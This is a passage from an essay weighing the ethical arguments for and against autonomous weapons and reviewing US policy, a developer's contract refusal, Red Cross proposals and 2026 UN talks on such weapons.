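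Even if the software becomes good enough to replace a person's decision, it could be used to check that decision instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator would wrongly fire at 2 per cent of civilians and the software at 1 per cent. If the gun fires only when both identify the target as an attacker, and their mistakes are independent, the rate falls to 0.02 per cent. In practice it would fall less, because smoke can cause both to make the same mistake. The check would also stop the gun from firing at some attackers. If the operator and the software each miss 10 per cent of attackers, again independently, the gun would not fire at 19 per cent of them, and some soldiers may die as a result.

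A veto of this kind would stop many of the angry or frightened shots that worry Arkin, and a person would still make each decision to kill. His argument therefore supports full delegation only where nobody can respond in time, or where the attackers missed because of the extra check would kill more people than the check saves.

### Moral judgement without rules

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, 2015) argues that moral judgement cannot be codified. On this view, no list of rules gives the right answer in every case, because people also need judgement to see which considerations matter and how much. For example, the rule of proportionality requires judgement about what counts as "excessive" harm to civilians. A robot that only follows rules will therefore sometimes kill wrongly in situations its programmers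 did not foresee.

The best reply is that software no longer has to work from a list of rules. Language models learn from examples and can give sensible answers about cases for which nobody wrote a rule, so a machine might learn to judge well even if ethics cannot be codified. But an army would have difficulty knowing whether the machine had learned to do so, because it could not prove the machine's judgement correct from rules and, in the hardest cases, would have no agreed answers to test it against.

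This objection is about whether a person capable of judgement is involved shortly before the killing. A landmine follows a very simple rule, to explode under pressure, and cannot take into account that the person stepping on it is a child. An artillery shell has no judgement either, but an officer judged the target shortly before it landed. A conscript who obeys without reflection may exercise no judgement for months, but he is still able to, and the sight of a child may make him stop.

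The objection is therefore strongest when a weapon keeps attacking long after anyone last considered the situation, as mines already did and as a robot hunting through a village all day would. It is weak when a robot fires two seconds after its operator has chosen a target.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if it always does what a good soldier would do. They imagine a racist who wants to kill members of an ethnic group and enlists because a just war lets him do it lawfully. He shoots only legitimate targets, but many people still think it would be wrong to send him if a decent soldier were available. A robot is more like a sociopath who obeys the law but cares nothing about the people he shoots, and he too seems a bad choice.

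One reply is that these examples disturb us because we expect such men to commit crimes once nobody is watching. If we were certain they never would, we would have less reason to keep them at home. Scanlon's view that an agent's reasons do not generally determine whether an act is permissible would also defeat the argument. And a weapon does not need its own reasons if the person using it has good ones, as when a gunner fires a shell to protect a village.

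The comparison with the gunner is weaker for a robot with wide freedom to choose targets. The patrol's sergeant would have a reason for sending it into the orchard, but might have none for killing the particular man it shot there.

The objection that robots do not act for the right reasons also applies to a conscript who fires because his sergeant will punish him if he doesn't. Few people conclude that every lawful shot he fires is wrong. A defender of the argument could reply that the conscript is at least capable of caring, but a capacity he never uses makes no difference to the man he shoots. If acting for the wrong reasons is enough to rule out robots, it also rules out a large share of the soldiers in history. At most, the argument gives an army some reason to prefer a conscientious soldier when a robot would do no better, and a substantial reduction in civilian deaths would outweigh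 that reason.

### Dignity and respect

Other critics focus on the person who dies. Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called for a moratorium on such weapons in 2013. He later argued that the weapons reduce people to data and leave them nobody to appeal to for mercy.

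Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) makes the related argument that even enemies owe each other a minimum of respect. This respect requires some relationship between the person who kills and the person who dies, which may be missing if software selects a person whom no human has considered. Sparrow accepted that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, as it does in the treatment of corpses.

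The best reply is that being killed respectfully is worth little compared with staying alive. Suppose soldiers searching a village would kill four civilians by mistake and robots would kill two. An army that sent soldiers for the sake of dignity would let two more people die, and it is hard to see how that would respect those people. The survey also suggests that soldiers do not always show respect.

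The objection that robots violate human dignity because they kill without individual attention to the victim also applies to much older weapons, and anyone who accepts it has to condemn most killing in modern war. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, while a patrol's robot at least checks whether the person has a weapon. Artillery crews rarely see the people they kill. A conscript may see the enemy's face and still regard him only as a target.

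A narrower version of the objection requires only that a person has decided that the people in a certain place, at about a certain time, may be attacked. An officer who orders artillery fire on a trench meets this requirement, because the officer has considered the people there as a group and has evidence that they are soldiers. A robot that searches a village for a day may kill someone whom nobody has considered even as part of a group. The narrower objection therefore applies to broad delegation and to mines that stay active for years, but not to ordinary artillery.

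### Cheaper wars

Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die. If robots take the soldiers' place, the argument goes, leaders will hesitate less. Arkin's premises could then all be true and civilians could still be worse off, because

civilian deaths = number of wars × civilian deaths per war.

If robots cut civilian deaths per war by 30 per cent, 43 per cent more wars of a similar kind would cancel the gain, since 1 / 0.7 is about 1.43.

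The best reply is that body armour and battlefield medicine also save soldiers' lives, and few people think an army should withhold them to keep its government cautious. Losing fewer soldiers also helps countries defend themselves and makes it easier to intervene against a massacre. And soldiers' deaths may restrain governments less than proponents of the argument assume. Shay cites research suggesting that Americans accept casualties if they support the reasons for a war and believe that the government will see it through. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without a robot army to spare its soldiers, though we can't tell from one case how many wars the fear of casualties has prevented.

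Weapons and soldiers make war more likely when they reduce what the side that starts it stands to lose, and a remote-controlled robot does this as much as an autonomous one. Artillery has let armies kill from a safer distance for centuries. Landmines mostly increase an attacker's losses, so they may even discourage war. Conscripts have a mixed effect, because they give a ruler cheap soldiers but also spread the losses among families who may protest.

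Autonomy affects how many people an army needs. Shay pointed out in 2010 that each robot needed its own operator, so an army with robots required at least as many people as one without. If one person could direct fifty armed robots, a government could fight a large war with few recruits. This is a reason to monitor the number of robots per operator, whether or not each robot chooses its own targets.

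### An officer's advice against armed ground robots

In a paper for the Naval War College, Shay, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, advised commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan not to use robots armed to kill, even under remote control. The US military had sent at least 6,000 ground robots to the two countries, mainly for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and she did credit those with good results.

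She argued on legal grounds that operators would mistake more civilians for fighters. A robot's camera gave a narrower and less detailed view than a soldier's eyes. Buildings weakened the radio signal, so an operator in a town had to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot and watch for danger while looking at a screen. Control from another continent was impractical because satellite signals took about half a second to make the round trip. A robot moving at three feet a second would travel 18 inches before the operator's command to stop reached it.

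The limits on distance no longer hold. The operator of the Ukrainian machine gun at the crossroads sat about 10 kilometres away, and Starlink's low-orbit satellites have a much shorter delay than the high-orbit ones Shay described. Cameras have also improved, although an operator still sees only what they show. Distraction is as much of a problem as before for the patrol, because its operator is walking through the village with everyone else.

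Shay's second argument concerned counterinsurgency, in which an army tries to win the population's trust while fighting enemies who live among it. US doctrine called for restrained force and personal contact, and General David Petraeus told soldiers to take off their sunglasses when they met local people. Driving a robot into a family's home and opening fire would show the family no respect and suggest that the Americans would rather risk villagers' lives than their own. This is still a good reason against using the armed robot in the patrol's village, where families live, but it has little bearing on a deserted crossroads in Ukraine.

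Third, Shay argued that the military profession requires soldiers to accept danger in return for the right, granted by society, to inflict harm. On this view, a soldier who uses an armed robot solely to avoid being harmed breaks that bargain. As stated, the argument would also count against long-range artillery. Walzer's claim that soldiers must accept some risk *for the sake of civilians* is easier to defend, because it counts against a robot only when the robot moves danger onto civilians.

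Shay also used the survey from Iraq but reached almost the opposite conclusion from Arkin. Arkin wanted to take some decisions away from soldiers with such attitudes, whereas Shay thought it premature to give them a weapon that distanced them from the people they shot. A remote operator may feel more detached than a rifleman but also less afraid, and the survey cannot settle the disagreement because it did not compare the two.

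Supporters of armed ground robots compared them to the Predator, an armed uncrewed aircraft. Shay answered that a Predator could reach targets that no soldiers were near, whereas a ground robot's operator was close enough for soldiers to do the shooting themselves. She therefore saw no military need to arm the robot. The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument more than her others, because drones there can make it deadly for a soldier to stand where a robot can.

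### Degrees of delegation

A commander who lets a robot choose targets can still limit where it does so, for how long, what it may attack, and whether it may start a fight or only respond to one. The arguments apply to some of these arrangements much more than to others:

| What the robot may do | Where and for how long | Objections that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy a grenade about to hit a vehicle | A few metres, under a second | Hardly any |
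| Finish an attack on a gun position that a person chose, after the link fails | One position, under a minute | Judgement, weakly, because people may have moved |
| Fire at military vehicles on a closed road | One crossroads, an hour | Judgement, and dignity because the crews may die |
| Fire at people who are shooting at the patrol | One lane, a few minutes | Right reasons and dignity, and judgement if civilians are near |
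| Search for fighters and attack them | A whole village, a day | Judgement, right reasons and dignity, all strongly |

The table leaves out the argument that robots make governments more willing to go to war, because the strength of that argument depends on how many soldiers the robots replace. A government will not go to war because it has one robot that intercepts grenades, but it might if it had thousands of them.

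Limiting the area and duration of a robot's mission reduces the chance of a wrongful attack. Suppose a robot that guards a tenth of a square kilometre for an hour encounters four villagers. If the village is equally busy throughout, a robot that covers a whole square kilometre for ten hours encounters about 400. If the robot wrongly attacks 1 in 1,000 of the villagers it encounters, the chance of at least one wrongful attack rises from 0.4 per cent on the shorter mission to 33 per cent on the longer one. The person who approves the longer mission also has to predict what the village will be like ten hours later.

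Restricting a robot to tanks makes recognition easier but answers the objection about dignity only in part, since a tank usually has people inside.

The distinction between defence and attack matters less in law than in ethics, because the legal rules on attacks also cover force used in defence. But if a man is shooting at the patrol, that is strong evidence that he is a legitimate target, and delay could get a soldier killed. A commander could still stretch "defence" too far by sending the robot forward until somebody shoots at it, so the order would have to limit the robot's movements as well as its fire.

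### American policy

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department published a revised version in January 2023, and an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision did not prohibit any particular weapon system. US policy could therefore permit the patrol's robot to operate with its autonomous firing switched on.

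According to the Department of Defense's summary of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must have performed well under realistic conditions. The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed robots against objects such as incoming missiles. This kind of defense is among the least controversial forms of delegation.

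The word "appropriate" is vague, and Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The term "autonomous weapon" is also disputed. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions but keep their basic structure.

These rules may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. It also ordered an annual review of the directive, which previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", so an armed system might be corrected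 only after it had killed someone.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary against hastily revising the 2023 directive. Gallego credited the directive with keeping these weapons within geographical limits, letting people end their use and making them harder for an enemy to manipulate. The senator feared that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops so that the host country would restrict or expel American forces.

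The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more specific rules that June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. As Liang describes them, people would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version was less specific, and that summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

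### A developer's refusal

Some limits on autonomous weapons come from the companies that supply the AI. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI companies to allow it "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive measures against the company.

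Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. His objection resembles the one that Arkin's comparison assumes abilities nobody has shown, so better test results could answer it. They would not answer Asaro's objection, which does not depend on how well the models perform.

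The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or block its use. A company can still decline to sign a contract, but other companies may be willing to supply the same thing.

### The Red Cross proposals and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed stricter rules in 2021. Besides the supervision and the ban on targeting people that Devitt reports, it wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. States would also limit the area, duration and scale of their use.

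These rules would allow a vehicle to shoot down grenades, subject to the same limits, but would forbid the patrol's robot to choose people as targets, even people who were firing at the soldiers. This is a real drawback when the radio link is down and a private is lying in the open. But a ban on attacking people is easier to write into an order than a standard such as "appropriate" judgement, and it removes the need for software to recognise civilians, surrender and wounds before firing at a person.

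Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026, they ended a week of talks in Geneva by agreeing to work on an international instrument over the next two years. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the conference's chair as saying that states will start drafting it. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

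About 100 countries wanted a binding agreement, according to Reuters, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

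Some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating outside the convention if the talks stall. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, and most states joined the resulting treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined, and several countries bordering Russia have recently left. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could come sooner and be stricter, but it would probably not bind the armies most likely to use such weapons.
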